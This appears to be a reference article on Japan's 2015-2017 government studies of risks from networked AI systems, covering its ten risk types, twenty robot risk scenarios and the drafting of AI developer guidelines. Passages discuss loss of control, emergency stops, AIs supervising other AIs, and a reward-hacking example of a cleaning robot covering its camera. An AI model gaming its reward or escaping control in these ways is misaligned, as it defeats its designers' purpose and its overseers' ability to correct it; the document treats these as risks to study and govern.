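# Risks of networked AI systems in Japan's Conference toward AI Network Society

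## How the Ministry defined AI networking and its risks, 2015 to April 2016

The Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議) is an expert body that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened in October 2016. It studies what happens to society when artificial intelligence (AI) systems join communications networks and connect with one another. The Ministry, which is responsible for telecommunications policy, had already run a shorter inquiry into the same subject, the Conference on Networking among AIs (AIネットワーク化検討会議), from February to June 2016. That study group wrote the first risk study and a set of twenty risk scenarios. The Conference toward AI Network Society took over the work and in July 2017 released draft guidelines for AI developers, for discussion among the G7 countries and at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

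### From the 2015 report to the Conference

The call for a risk study dates from 2015. In February of that year, the Ministry's research institute convened a panel of specialists in communications, AI, cognitive psychology and economics, led by Jun Murai of Keio University, to look ahead to 2045. The panel published its conclusions in June in the Ministry's *インテリジェント化が加速する ICT の未来像に関する研究会 報告書 2015* (2015), usually shortened to "Report 2015". Most of the panel thought that no AI would match a human in both physical and social abilities by 2045. But they treated it as certain that machines with advanced powers of recognition, judgement and creation would arrive in the near future, and they wanted policy to be based on that assumption.

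The panel asked for an "Impact Study" of the effects on the economy and society, and a "Risk Study" of what could go wrong. Its initial examples of risk were unintended events caused by different intelligent systems mixing on the internet, malicious use of the systems, and an AI running out of control. The panel also forecast, in the English abstract, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Report 2015* (2015), that AI systems would coordinate with each other across fields and "achieve adjustments beyond humans' possible understanding". It counted this as progress, though the forecast reads more like a warning next to the panel's own list of risks.

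The 2016 study group first met on 2 February 2016, under a name that referred to assessing the impact of growing intelligence in information technology. At that meeting the members decided that the linking of AIs was the central development and renamed the group to reflect this. It had 37 members, including the chair, Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo, and Murai, who stayed on as adviser. Later slides by the Ministry's secretariat, *検討の背景及び今後の検討事項*, list the members: computer scientists and network engineers alongside lawyers, economists and philosophers, nearly all from universities and research institutes. The group held five full meetings and thirteen smaller ones, some of them in a subgroup on law and risk.

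The group took about ten weeks to produce an interim report, the Ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), dated 15 April. The title refers to a "Wisdom Network Society", the group's name for the future it hoped for, in which people live alongside AI networks and use them to connect their wisdom. The report includes the risk study and eight proposed principles for AI developers. A final report followed on 20 June.

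The Ministry then reorganised the study group into the Conference. According to the draft terms of reference, the Ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（案）*, the new body was to prepare guidelines for international discussion and develop the risk assessment further. Sudoh again chaired its first meeting, on 31 October 2016. The minutes, the Ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 第１回 議事概要* (2016), also show that industry was represented from the start, with executives from Microsoft's and IBM's Japanese companies attending in place of members.

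### What counts as AI networking

The study group's interim report defined AI networking as building and upgrading communications network systems that have AI as a component. Such a system is a networked AI system, called an "AI network system" in the papers of the time. AI networking overlaps with the Internet of Things, which connects physical objects to the internet to collect and use their data. It also includes links between machines and people, such as brain-machine interfaces, which are not easily classed as part of the Internet of Things.

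The group expected AI networking to advance through four stages, which it adapted from Report 2015.

1. **AI working alone.** An AI helps people without coordinating with other AIs. Searching for precedents in a law office is one example. "Alone" does not mean offline, since the AI may well work through the internet.
2. **AIs linked to each other.** Networks form among AIs, and parts of society begin to adjust themselves automatically. A self-driving car, for instance, exchanges data with sensors and servers on roadside poles, which pass on the state of the road surface to the cars behind. The group also foresaw AIs that would combine and direct several specialised AIs, and AIs that would automatically exchange what they had learned.
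3. **AI extending human abilities.** Sensors, robots and brain-reading technology enlarge what a person can perceive and do. Murai's panel had given the example of moving an artificial limb by thought.
4. **Humans and AI networks coexisting.** The network surrounds people like air and becomes indispensable to nearly everyone. The group compared it to a capable butler, or to a friend or relative with whom one shares troubles.

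The group studied networks of AIs rather than single AIs mainly because Report 2015 had already made connection central to the change it described. The interim report also noted one opinion that a network of AIs might be more efficient than a single "monster AI". The subject suited a ministry responsible for telecommunications, though the group did not give that as a reason.

The group acknowledged that some AI systems work without a network connection. It included them anyway because it expected them to join networks gradually, and because the great majority could technically connect already. Almost any AI system of 2016 therefore counted as a potential part of a network, and several of the risks on the group's list would exist even if AI systems never communicated with each other.

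### Ten types of risk

The group defined a risk of AI networking as a negative effect on society that ought to be curbed in advance. It judged this against its vision of a good society, the Wisdom Network Society, and that society's basic principles, which include human dignity, individual autonomy, and the controllability and transparency of networked AI systems. It covered unemployment and falling incomes, which many people would call risks of AI, in its separate study of impacts.

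The ten types fall into two classes. A functional risk is that a networked AI system will not properly do what people expect of it. A risk to legal rights and interests is that the system will infringe something the law protects. The classes overlap. A car crash, for example, can be both a malfunction and an injury to someone's rights, so the group wanted engineers and lawyers to examine such cases together. The group described the list as illustrative and expected to find other risks. The examples below come from the secretariat's slides, and the expected stages come from the interim report.

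| Type of risk | Example | Stage at which the group expected it |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | | |
| Security | Hackers attack a system, perhaps without the victim noticing | AI working alone |
| Communications network | Many different AIs share a network and cause unintended events | AIs linked to each other |
| Opacity | Algorithms become so obscure that people can no longer control the system properly | AI working alone |
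| Loss of control | A system runs away and human control becomes difficult or impossible | Humans and AI networks coexisting |
| **Legal rights and interests** | | |
| Accidents | A self-driving car or robot causes an accident by its own decision | AI working alone |
| Crime | Criminals use AI in malware, or terrorists misuse autonomous weapons | AI working alone |
| Consumers | Improper use of a system harms consumers or young people | AI working alone |
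| Privacy | A system infers people's beliefs, health or future behaviour | AI working alone |
| Dignity and autonomy | A system invisibly manipulates how people make decisions | AI extending human abilities |
| Democracy and government | AI distorts voting, or blurs who is responsible for a decision of the state | Humans and AI networks coexisting |

Six of the ten types thus belong to the stage before AIs cooperate. The case for studying networks depends mainly on what the group expected to happen next.

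The group foresaw two changes in risk once AIs were linked to each other. The first is a new type of risk, in which the mere mixture of many different AIs on the same network produces events that nobody intended. Takafumi Nakanishi, a member, had submitted a paper to the group on this problem. The second change is that complex interactions among the AIs may increase existing risks to security, consumers and privacy, as well as those of accidents and crime. In the roadside example, if a sensor misreads the road surface and passes the error on, every car that relies on it may brake or fail to brake at the wrong moment. Each car would still be working as designed, so testing the cars one at a time would not reveal the fault.

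The group's list of enlarged risks does not include opacity. This is odd because the English abstract of Report 2015 had forecast coordination beyond human understanding, and a decision that passes through several AIs is presumably harder to trace than one made by a single AI.

Further in the future, the group feared, systems able to read and influence brain activity could manipulate a person's consciousness, and data from the brain would make the privacy problem worse. The group saw a risk of losing control only at the last stage, when systems would be highly autonomous. It also placed the risk to democracy at that stage, reasoning that a network surrounding everyone could steer the democratic process.

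This timetable is the weakest part of the study. The group attached no years to the stages in its account of the risks, and it didn't estimate probability or damage for the ten types. It did warn that networking advances continuously and that its forecast was a rough, provisional guide that should not stop anyone from preparing for surprises. The warning was sensible, because only two months later the group acknowledged in its final report, the Ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), that small, local losses of control could come much earlier, for instance when someone hijacks a robot's built-in software.

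### A method borrowed from risk regulation

The group looked to fields with longer experience for a way of handling these risks. Japan's food-safety authorities divide their work into risk assessment, management and communication, and ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management in organisations, has a similar structure. Assessment means locating a risk and estimating when harm might occur, how probable it is and how large it could be. Management means deciding on a response and carrying it out. Communication means exchanging information and opinions with the people concerned during both stages, partly to build trust and let them take part in decisions.

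Each of these is harder for AI than for food. Assessment relies on experience, and the group feared that new risks would appear faster than people could gain experience of them. Experts disagree, so somebody has to choose which science to rely on. The group asked how to make that choice but did not answer the question. Lay people tend to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. Management requires a political judgement that weighs a technology's risks against its benefits, and the group did not think engineers should make that judgement alone.

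The group considered the precautionary principle, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should take preventive measures without waiting for scientific proof. It noted that the principle had won international support, chiefly in environmental policy, but had no single agreed definition. It also took up the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that preventing one risk can create another, so a government that tries to apply the principle thoroughly may find that it calls for conflicting measures.

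The group took no side on the precautionary principle, and asked only that further work on prevention bear in mind both its merits and the criticism of it. Yet the group's own list of risks included the sort of case the principle's supporters have in mind. Loss of control at the last stage could be irreversible, and nobody could estimate its probability. The group did not work through what precaution would require in that case, or which new risks it might bring.

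The group favoured a mixture of economic incentives, public information, duties on companies to disclose information, impact assessments and self-regulation, because regulation alone has limits when officials canneasily know in advance how an uncertain risk will appear. It also listed, as a matter to examine, how to divide the work between binding law and soft law, meaning voluntary guidance without legal force.

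### Why scenarios

This is based on a distinction between risks whose probability and scale people can predict and risks for which this is difficult or impossible. The group classed accidents with self-driving cars and drones as predictable. Its example of an uncertain risk was humanity losing control of networked AI systems.

The group took this distinction from German administrative law. German lawyers traditionally spoke of a "danger" when harm was probable enough to justify police intervention, a "risk" when harm was less probable or impossible to recognise with certainty, and a "residual risk" when society had to accept it because of the limits of knowledge and technology. More recently, they have treated uncertainty as the main feature of a risk. On this view, the lack of a reliable probability does not justify state inaction.

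It does rule out the usual calculation, in which an assessor multiplies the probability of a harm by its size and compares the result with the cost of preventing it. Instead, the group's approach was to imagine several scenarios and prepare a response to each. For this it drew on an interview with Hideaki Shiroyama, a University of Tokyo professor who has written on risk assessment and the law. A scenario can show who would have to act and what they would need in place beforehand, though not how likely a harm is.

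The approach has an obvious weakness, because people can only write scenarios for events they can imagine, and the network risk is by definition a risk of events that nobody intended. As a safeguard, the group treated any judgement about an uncertain risk as provisional, since it rested on insufficient data, and wanted such judgements revisited as AI networking advanced and risks began to materialise. The group first tried the approach on robots, publishing twenty scenarios about them that June.

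## The twenty risk scenarios of June 2016 and the 2017 follow-up

The study group began with robots because it expected their use to spread quickly and thought people could easily picture the dangers of a physical machine. Engineers had usually used "robot" to mean a machine with sensors, a control system and moving parts, but the group used the word more loosely in the Ministry's final report. Once AI joins a network, a control system in one place can move many machines elsewhere. The scenarios therefore also cover self-driving cars, drones and even an AI linked to someone's brain.

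The group called the scenarios trial examples and offered them as a model for later ones. It hoped that developers and service providers would use them to plan their own precautions and the government would use them to make policy. Four members gave particular help with the writing, including Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer, and Nakanishi, who had written the paper on mixed AIs.

### How the table works

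The group wrote two scenarios for each of its ten types of risk. For each scenario, it estimated when the harm might first occur, how probable it was (from low to high) and how much damage it would do (from small to large). Where it could not judge, it wrote "uncertain". It then listed secondary risks (further harms that might follow) and set out responses under the headings of assessment, management and communication.

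The stages of AI networking are AI working alone (1), AIs linked to each other (2), AI extending human abilities (3), and humans and AI networks coexisting (4).

| Type of risk | Scenario | Stage | Probability | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Hackers break into a robot, steal data or misdirect it | 1 | High | Medium |
| Security | Hackers break into a cloud service that robots use, steal data or misdirect the robots | 2 | High | Large |
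| Communications network | A slow or failed network makes a robot stop or misbehave | 1 | High | Medium |
| Communications network | Unexpected links between modules make a robot misbehave | 2 | Low | Large |
| Opacity | A poor interface hides why a robot acted as it did | 1 | High | Small |
| Opacity | Several AIs jointly steer a robot, and nobody can trace its reasons | 2 | Medium | Large |
| Loss of control | An attacker hijacks a robot's built-in software | 1 | Low | Large |
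| Loss of control | A self-driving car fails and the driver cannot take over | 1 (2020s) | Medium | Medium |
| Accidents | A driver who has let go of the wheel cannot react in an emergency | 1 | Medium | Medium |
| Accidents | Self-driving cars share or amplify false information until traffic stops | 2 | Low | Large |
| Crime | Fraudsters use a friendly-looking humanoid robot to collect money | 1 | Medium | Medium |
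| Crime | Someone hijacks an AI linked to another person's brain and commits a crime through that person | 3 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Consumers | An owner fails to update a robot dog, and burglars exploit a virus in it | 1 | High | Medium |
| Consumers | A robot dog stops singing when the service provider goes bankrupt, and its elderly owner's health suffers | 2 | Medium | Medium |
| Privacy | A robot's profiling spreads false or discriminatory information about someone's health | 1 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
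| Privacy | A robot and a drone deliver unwanted goods | 2 | Medium | Medium |
| Dignity and autonomy | A robot manipulates the information people receive, and so their decisions | 2 | Medium | Large |
| Dignity and autonomy | A robot recreates a dead person from genes and other data | 3 | Low | Uncertain |
| Democracy and government | Foreigners "enter" Japan through remote-controlled robots, avoiding immigration checks | 1 | Low | Uncertain |
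| Democracy and government | Abandoned robots band together and demand political rights | 4 | Low | Large |

The hacked cloud service is the only scenario that combines high probability with large damage. In it, hackers attack a cloud service or another networked AI system that robots depend on, and steal data or send the robots false commands. The secondary risks are crime and harm to privacy and consumers. For instance, a burglar might use data from household robots to learn when the owners are out.

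Risk assessment means estimating the effects of a leak and looking for weaknesses in the service. Risk management means keeping logs so that investigators can reconstruct the attack, repairing the weaknesses and, if necessary, repeating the integration tests, which run connected parts together. Risk communication means sharing information about the incident and explaining the countermeasures. The group's framework also called for identifying who manages each risk, but the table doesn't assign these tasks to anyone. That is a serious gap when a robot maker, a cloud company and an owner all have some control over the same machine.

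### What connection changes

Ten scenarios belong to stage 1, seven to stage 2, two to stage 3 and one to stage 4. These counts are a poor guide to where most of the danger lies, because the group wrote exactly two scenarios for every type of risk. The ratings are more informative. The group expected large damage in five of the seven stage 2 scenarios, but in only one of the ten stage 1 scenarios.

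Six types of risk have one scenario at stage 1 and another at stage 2, when AIs are connected to one another. For four of them (security, communications networks, opacity and accidents), the group judged that the damage would rise to large at stage 2, while the probability would fall or stay the same.

The clearest case is an unexpected link between modules. AI networking lets engineers combine modules flexibly, but the group feared that modules would also connect in unplanned ways and make a robot misbehave, which could lead to security failures, accidents and loss of control. The group proposed finding the cause and, if necessary, repeating the integration tests. But a test covers only the combinations that someone thinks to try, and this scenario involves combinations that nobody anticipated. At least one participant wanted integration tests across makers and countries, which would catch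 more of them.

When several AIs jointly steer a robot, their interactions may become so complex that nobody can trace how or why the robot acted. This scenario covers opacity, which the April list of enlarged risks had left out. The group wanted logs, tests, and a routine exchange of information between users and developers before anything goes wrong. The logs could show which AI sent which command, but they might not show why if each AI's reasoning is itself obscure.

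In the traffic scenario, self-driving cars pass false information to one another or "resonate", presumably meaning that each car's reaction reinforces the others', until the traffic system breaks down and accidents follow. The group proposed preparing for manual operation and telling the public in advance what to do. Manual operation requires people who can still drive, but in one of its loss-of-control scenarios the group imagined drivers whose skills had declined too far to take over from a failing car. It proposed tests and courses to maintain those skills, so the safeguard against a traffic collapse depends on how well those courses work.

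In the drone scenario, a household robot talks with its owner, and a drone connected to it automatically delivers products related to the conversation. The owner does not want the products and has no proper way to correct the system. The harm comes from combining two services, not from a breakdown or an attack, and the owner may not know which company to complain to. The group suggested a complaints desk, limits on robots' and drones' access to the home, and transparency rules, with a standard format for contact details.

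The owner of the singing robot dog has a similar problem, because the dog depends on a company the owner may hardly have noticed. The group proposed data portability, which lets people move their data to another provider, and clearer information about which services a robot relies on.

### Early loss of control and spreading failures

Both loss-of-control scenarios belong to stage 1, although in April the group had forecast loss of control for stage 4. The group concluded that small, local losses of control could come early, and that people needed to prepare for them promptly wherever they used networked AI systems.

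This is reasonable, but it partly depends on a change of meaning. The April forecast was about systems that escape human control through their own autonomy, while in June the group described a robot controlled by an attacker and a car whose driver cannot intervene. The new scenarios give no reason to expect runaway systems any sooner.

Two other types of risk moved to earlier stages, though the group did not mention them in its conclusions. It placed the manipulation of people's decisions at stage 2 instead of stage 3, and the evasion of immigration checks, possibly by terrorists, at stage 1 instead of stage 4. These shifts weaken the case for assigning each type of risk to a single stage.

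The group also concluded that a security breach, an accident or a loss of control in one robot may cause the same problem in others on the network, so it called for measures covering the whole system.

In the hijacked robot scenario, an attacker takes over the robot's firmware (its built-in software) or installs a malicious update. The robot behaves unexpectedly, and other robots then stop or go out of control too. The proposed response is to disconnect the robot from the network, stop or restart it, and then restore it. Meanwhile, it may be difficult to find anything else to do the robot's work, which the group listed as a risk in itself. Disconnecting the robot therefore becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it.

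The group placed this scenario at stage 1, before AIs cooperate. Sharing a network may be enough for a failure to spread between robots. Stopping the spread is harder, because a maker can usually disconnect only its own robots. The group did not decide who should coordinate a response across the network.

### Robots that demand the vote

In the only scenario at stage 4, people throw robots away, and these "stray robots" band together to demand the vote and other rights. The group rated the probability low and the damage large, with loss of control as a secondary risk. It left open whether robots could ever be intelligent enough to make such a demand, and whether they would make it if they could. It suggested a registration system to prevent stray robots, discussion of how humans and robots should relate to each other, and advance limits on developing AI that might rebel against humans.

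A few days later, Amanda Whalen covered the scenarios in *Rogue Robots*, an article for the website Anime News Network that cited the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun*. Whalen gave the correct stage and ratings for the scenario in which robots demand rights. The article also reported a suggestion that AI should have "a programmed fear of rising up against humanity", but the group's table contains no such proposal.

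The misreading probably comes from the Japanese word おそれ (*osore*), which can mean "fear" but in official documents often means a risk that something bad will happen. The table's phrase 反乱するおそれのある人工知能 means "AI that might rebel". The group used the word in the same way elsewhere in the final report, when it warned that a narrow definition of robots might fail to capture what they actually do. The misreading may have originated in the English article or in the newspaper's earlier account.

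Whalen also attributed human misconduct to robots in two cases. The article described robots casting aside their human masters, whereas the table describes people abandoning robots. Whalen also warned that humanoid robots might commit fraud, but the group was concerned that criminals would use them to collect money from victims.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are expert judgements. The group published no model or data to support them, and it did not define "high" or "large" or specify the period the ratings cover. A high probability could mean that an event will probably happen somewhere in Japan, or that it will probably happen to any given robot. Nobody can therefore check the ratings properly or use them to calculate whether a precaution is worth its cost.

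Some of the ratings are also inconsistent. The group rated the probability of harmful health profiling as uncertain, although it expected this at stage 1. Yet it rated a robot rights movement at stage 4 as improbable without knowing whether one was possible. "Uncertain" would have been a better rating for the movement, and perhaps also for the unexpected links between modules. The group was more careful about the robot that recreates a dead person, leaving the damage rating open because any answer would involve a value judgement.

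The twenty ratings are the same in the draft by the Ministry's Institute for Information and Communications Policy (2016) and in the Ministry's final summary. The final summary describes the scenarios more cautiously, adding the word "trial", but it repeats the draft's error of listing accidents twice among the secondary risks of unexpected links. The members may well have debated the ratings before the draft, but the published table shows only one estimate for each scenario and no disagreement.

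The ratings are most useful as a record of what informed people worried about in 2016. The proposed responses have more lasting value, because keeping logs and being able to disconnect a robot make sense whether an attack is likely or not. The group itself asked people from each field to keep adding scenarios and correcting the ratings as AI networking advanced.

### The 2017 assessment

The Conference continued the work in a different form. Shiroyama, whose interview had informed the scenario approach, chaired its subcommittee on impact assessment. The members included executives from the Japanese subsidiaries of Google, Microsoft and IBM, as well as lawyers, economists and a representative of a group concerned with technology for older people.

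The Ministry planned to complete an advance assessment by summer 2017, in time to inform the draft guidelines for AI developers, and to continue with separate assessments of each field. Both kinds of assessment started from use cases, meaning concrete situations in which people use AI, and covered benefits as well as risks. The advance assessment covered ten use cases, including disaster response, vehicles, farming and bank lending.

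The Conference expected large benefits from connecting AI systems, because linked systems could optimise a whole operation in real time. But in the Ministry's summary of the draft 2017 report, the Conference also warned about problems that can arise when every system works as its owner intends.

One such problem is conflict between goals. Old and new AI systems of many kinds will share networks, and some will have competing or opposed aims, so they will need to negotiate. For example, one AI might send delivery vans along the fastest routes while another tries to keep traffic out of residential streets. Neither would be faulty, but they would need a way to decide which goal takes priority.

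Japanese industry was already interested in this problem. The study group's 2016 final report noted that the Council on Competitiveness-Nippon, a private body that advises the government on industrial policy, had begun a project on how AIs could adjust their behaviour through communication and negotiation. It is harder to decide whose interests should prevail when the AIs cannot satisfy everyone. The Conference identified the need for negotiation but did not propose rules for it.

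The Conference also feared that linking the AIs rival firms use to set prices could lead to coordinated prices and weaker competition. Customers would pay more, while the firms might profit and have little reason to complain. Checking logs and integration tests for errors would not reveal the harm unless someone also examined the prices. The Conference added that businesses might come to depend on the terms on which they can connect to a powerful AI network or obtain data.

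It also warned that an organisation may be unable to answer its customers or satisfy a regulator's inspection if it cannot explain an AI's decision.

To address the technical side of these problems, the Conference called for research into systems that could monitor other AIs, warn of trouble, and stop, disconnect or repair them. This would apply the response for a hijacked robot across a whole network. However, a supervising AI on the same network might also fail or be attacked.

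The Conference completed its report in July 2017. In April 2018, the Ministry's secretariat presented a further study of problems that networking creates or amplifies, mainly at stage 2. Its case studies included fully automated driving, medical diagnosis, hiring and insurance. The Conference still included opaque decisions and loss of control among the main concerns in its Report 2018.

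## From eight proposed principles to the 2017 draft guidelines

When the G7's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan, in April 2016, Japan handed out a one-page proposal, the Ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It set out eight principles for developers of AI that will join a network. Japan wanted governments to work towards an international guideline, using the OECD's privacy and security guidelines as a reference. The other countries agreed to pursue the discussion.

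The study group had drawn up the principles for its interim report earlier that month, before it published the twenty robot scenarios. Most of the principles address a type of risk on the group's list. For example, transparency addresses opacity, and safety addresses accidents. But the group wrote no separate principle for the risk that a mixture of AIs on one network causes events nobody intended. It put that risk under controllability, the ability of humans to supervise, correct or stop an AI system.

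### The 2016 plan for controllability

Under the plan in the Ministry's interim report, developers would first assess three ways a networked AI system might stop working properly: many different AIs might mix on the same network, a user or an outsider might alter an AI, or an AI might alter itself.

Developers would then build in controls that limit what an AI can do, by restricting its access to networks and the outside world, narrowing its abilities and providing an emergency stop. They would also build in controls that shape its aims, through rules, goals, a procedure for value judgements and a reward function (the score that a learning system is trained to increase). The group also wanted the parts of a networked system to behave consistently with each other.

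Once a system was running, people would need to decide who had the right to control each part. The group suggested looking at virtualisation, which uses software to divide one physical network into separate ones, as a way to isolate an AI.

For both kinds of control, the group cited *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines how people could keep control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. The citation, in a telecommunications ministry's policy paper, shows that the group was considering more than faulty robots.

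The two kinds of control have different weaknesses. An AI that directs traffic is useless without access to the network, so its owner can restrict that access only partly. Goals and rewards leave the AI free to work, but they help only if the designer has specified them well. An emergency stop works only for someone with the authority and means to use it, which is why it matters so much who holds control rights when several companies' systems are connected. The group listed nearly all of these measures as matters to examine and did not say how to carry them out.

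### From eight principles to nine

The Conference took over the drafting in October 2016. On 28 December its secretariat issued a discussion paper for public comment. The paper appears in the Ministry's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017). The secretariat proposed a ninth principle, collaboration, to bring out the benefits of AI networking. The Conference's vice-chair, Hitoshi Mitomo, had warned that too much emphasis on risk would give a gloomy impression.

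The nine principles appeared in a draft report in June 2017. The table compares the wording in the G7 handout with the June wording, which is taken from the overview of the Conference's *報告書2017（案）* (2017).

| Principle | April 2016 | June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collaboration | None | Pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work together |
| 2. Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain the system's decisions |
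| 3. Controllability | Ensure controllability by humans | Pay attention to controllability |
| 4. Safety | Take care that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties | Take care that the system does not harm their lives, bodies or property through actuators or similar means |
| 5. Security | Ensure robustness and dependability | Pay attention to security |
| 6. Privacy | Take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties | The same |
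| 7. Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | The same |
| 8. User assistance | Take care that the system helps users and gives them suitable choices | The same |
| 9. Accountability | Fulfil accountability to users and other stakeholders | Try to fulfil it |

The Conference weakened the wording of every principle that had called for a result. Developers no longer had to "ensure" transparency, controllability or security, and they only had to try to be accountable. The Conference kept the verbs in the principles that had called only for care. The Japanese verb also changed, from 確保する (ensure) to 留意する (pay attention to), so translation does not explain the difference.

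The public consultation probably contributed to the change. In December the secretariat was still suggesting that developers should ensure effective supervision of AI. The weaker wording came after respondents complained that nobody could guarantee control.

Another change is that the 2017 principle refers to "the AI system", whereas in 2016 developers were to ensure control of the whole networked AI system. The new wording is fairer to developers, who cannot control other people's machines, but it leaves open who should look after the network as a whole, where the study group had expected some of the worst problems.

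The secretariat clearly chose the order of the principles for the message it would send. It put collaboration first partly to make networking conspicuous, and partly so that anyone who quoted only the first two or three principles would mention both benefits and risks. The alternative was to begin with transparency and controllability, which concern AI in particular. When a respondent later asked for ethics to come first, the Conference replied, perhaps accurately, that the order did not rank the principles by value.

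### Controllability: supervision by humans or by other AI

According to the June overview, developers should try to verify and validate a system's controllability in advance. Verification checks that a system meets its formal specification, and validation checks that it does what people need. As far as the technology allows, developers should also pay attention to how well humans "or other trustworthy AI" can supervise the system and respond to trouble. Supervision includes monitoring and warnings, and a response might be to stop, disconnect or repair the system.

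The secretariat had gone further in December. It suggested testing any AI with a high or uncertain risk of escaping control in a closed space, such as a laboratory without outside connections, before it was used in society. It also singled out "reward hacking", in which an AI technically achieves its goal but defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. The Conference kept reward hacking as an example in a footnote to the 2017 guidelines.

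The idea of AI supervisors came from engineers in the Conference. Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo argued that controlling a whole network might require AIs built to control other AIs. Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications pointed out that a swarm can behave very differently from its individual members, and thought that using machines to check other machines might be the right approach.

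There was a good practical case for letting AI systems supervise each other, since no person can follow thousands of exchanges between machines as they happen. However, the word "or" in the 2017 text allows one AI to supervise another with no human supervising either. The June overview does not explain what makes a supervising AI trustworthy or who could overrule it. Requiring that a human be able to stop the supervising AI would have kept more of the 2016 principle.

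Yoichiro Itakura, the lawyer who had helped with the scenarios, warned that an emergency stop could itself cause accidents and confusion. Itakura wanted a procedure for handing control back to people, and thought emergency controls were a strong candidate for technical standards.

One respondent to the first consultation objected to the whole principle, arguing that it was unclear whether anyone could stop an AI safely and that the Conference should instead help society decide which risks to accept. The Conference answered in the Ministry's published replies that the principle was not a standard developers had to meet, and that they should do what their technology allowed and explain the limits of their control. This answer is reasonable for a minor product. But if developers admit that nobody can reliably stop a system that could cause great harm, the question of whether to release it should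 follow, and the Conference did not address that question.

### Safety: from bodies to property

The Conference extended the safety principle from life and body to property, so it now covers a warehouse robot that damages goods without hurting anyone. But the new wording focuses on harm through actuators, the parts that let a machine move or act physically. Harm from bad advice fits less easily, although the phrase "or similar means" could be read to include it.

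Here too, developers should verify and validate their systems in advance, and take measures for inherent and functional safety throughout development. Inherent safety means reducing the hazard itself, for instance by limiting a robot's strength or speed. Functional safety means adding functions that reduce the remaining risk, such as a sensor that halts the robot when someone comes near.

Developers should also try to explain the thinking behind any system that makes decisions about people's safety. The December paper gave the example of an AI that decides whom to protect first. Susumu Hirano, who chaired the subcommittee on the principles, had argued that makers of self-driving cars would face such choices at the design stage and should tell users what they had chosen. Under the principle, developers still make the choice themselves.

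### Transparency without source code

In 2016 the study group had wanted developers to avoid "black box" algorithms, record what their systems did and give AI some ability to explain itself. Early in the Conference's discussions, Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN said source code should be transparent, along with logs of an AI's actions, communications and decisions.

Other members urged caution. One member, Maruyama, wanted "reasonable transparency" rather than complete transparency, because strict requirements could discourage development and it is often unclear how deep learning systems reach their decisions. In December the secretariat proposed a compromise for AI that affects people's safety or makes important decisions about them. Developers should make inputs, outputs and communications verifiable, but would only have to make reasonable efforts to do the same for the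 reasoning in between.

The June draft calls for transparency "within a reasonable scope", given the technology and its use. It does not envisage disclosing algorithms, source code or training data, and it also calls for respect for privacy and trade secrets.

There are good reasons for this. Training data may contain personal information, and a customer refused a loan will learn little from millions of lines of code. A record of the system's inputs, its outputs and the reasons for them would be more useful. But an outside investigator who suspects that the training data is biased may need to see it, and the draft does not encourage developers to provide it.

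A respondent asked whether deep learning counted as transparent if the researchers understood what they had put in and how the system had learned. The Conference said yes, provided that the developer could verify the inputs and outputs, explain the results and be ready to account for them to users. On this reading, a system can be transparent even if only its developer can examine it and everyone else has to rely on the developer's explanation.

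### Collaboration and the spread of failures

Under the collaboration principle, developers should share relevant information, follow international standards, support common data formats and open interfaces, and license essential patents on fair terms. Yet the study group had found that a failure in one robot could cause failures in others on the same network. By making systems easier to connect, the principle could also make it easier for such failures to spread.

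The principle's supporters can reply that companies will connect their systems anyway. Improvised links will probably cause more unexpected faults than links that follow a published standard. Common formats would also make it easier to combine logs from several makers, test their products together and send a stop command that works on every machine. The secretariat expected the principle to help contain the risks of connection as well as increase the benefits. Supporters can also argue that it would protect competition, because a dominant company could otherwise shut out its rivals by refusing to connect.

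But a standard that every maker adopts can give every product the same weakness. Making connection easier also encourages people to link systems that would be safer apart. Two members suggested limits. Toshiya Jitsuzumi, an economist, said the principle should still allow refusing a connection on security grounds. Toshio Iwamoto, the president of the IT company NTT Data, thought that once networked AI had become part of society's infrastructure, only AI that met a certain standard should be allowed to connect.

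Neither limit appears among the explanatory points in the June overview, which are all about making connection easier. The draft takes some account of the danger, since the controllability principle provides for disconnecting a faulty system. But it treats disconnection as a response to trouble, and some of the most useful decisions come earlier, before two systems are linked. Jitsuzumi's exception would have been easy to add and would have made the principle safer.

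### Why the Conference chose soft law

The Conference intended the guidelines as soft law from the start. At an international forum that the Ministry held in March 2017, participants from government, industry and universities in Japan, the United States and Europe broadly favoured a non-binding approach. In slides about the Conference's work, Tsuchiya (2018) described the aim as guidelines shared internationally by many kinds of stakeholder, to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks.

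The secretariat's main argument was that it was premature to create legal rules on connecting AI systems while the technology was in its infancy, at least until harm had become clearly likely. Meanwhile, it thought governments should monitor developments and exchange information. Waiting makes sense for disputes over access or patents, which courts and regulators can resolve later. It is much less convincing for an irreversible loss of control, because the evidence might not appear until the damage occurs.

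Soft law also drew criticism on business grounds. In a 2018 consultation on the Conference's later principles for using AI, one respondent said that unpredictable, improvised soft law would discourage investment and that properly designed legislation would be better. The Ministry's Institute for Information and Communications Policy published a reply arguing that legislation could discourage both the development and the use of AI at such an early stage.

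### Objections to the draft

The first consultation closed on 31 January 2017, and a second covered the June draft. Business groups took part, including the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), which submitted an opinion in the first round. The published summaries do not name the people or companies behind individual comments.

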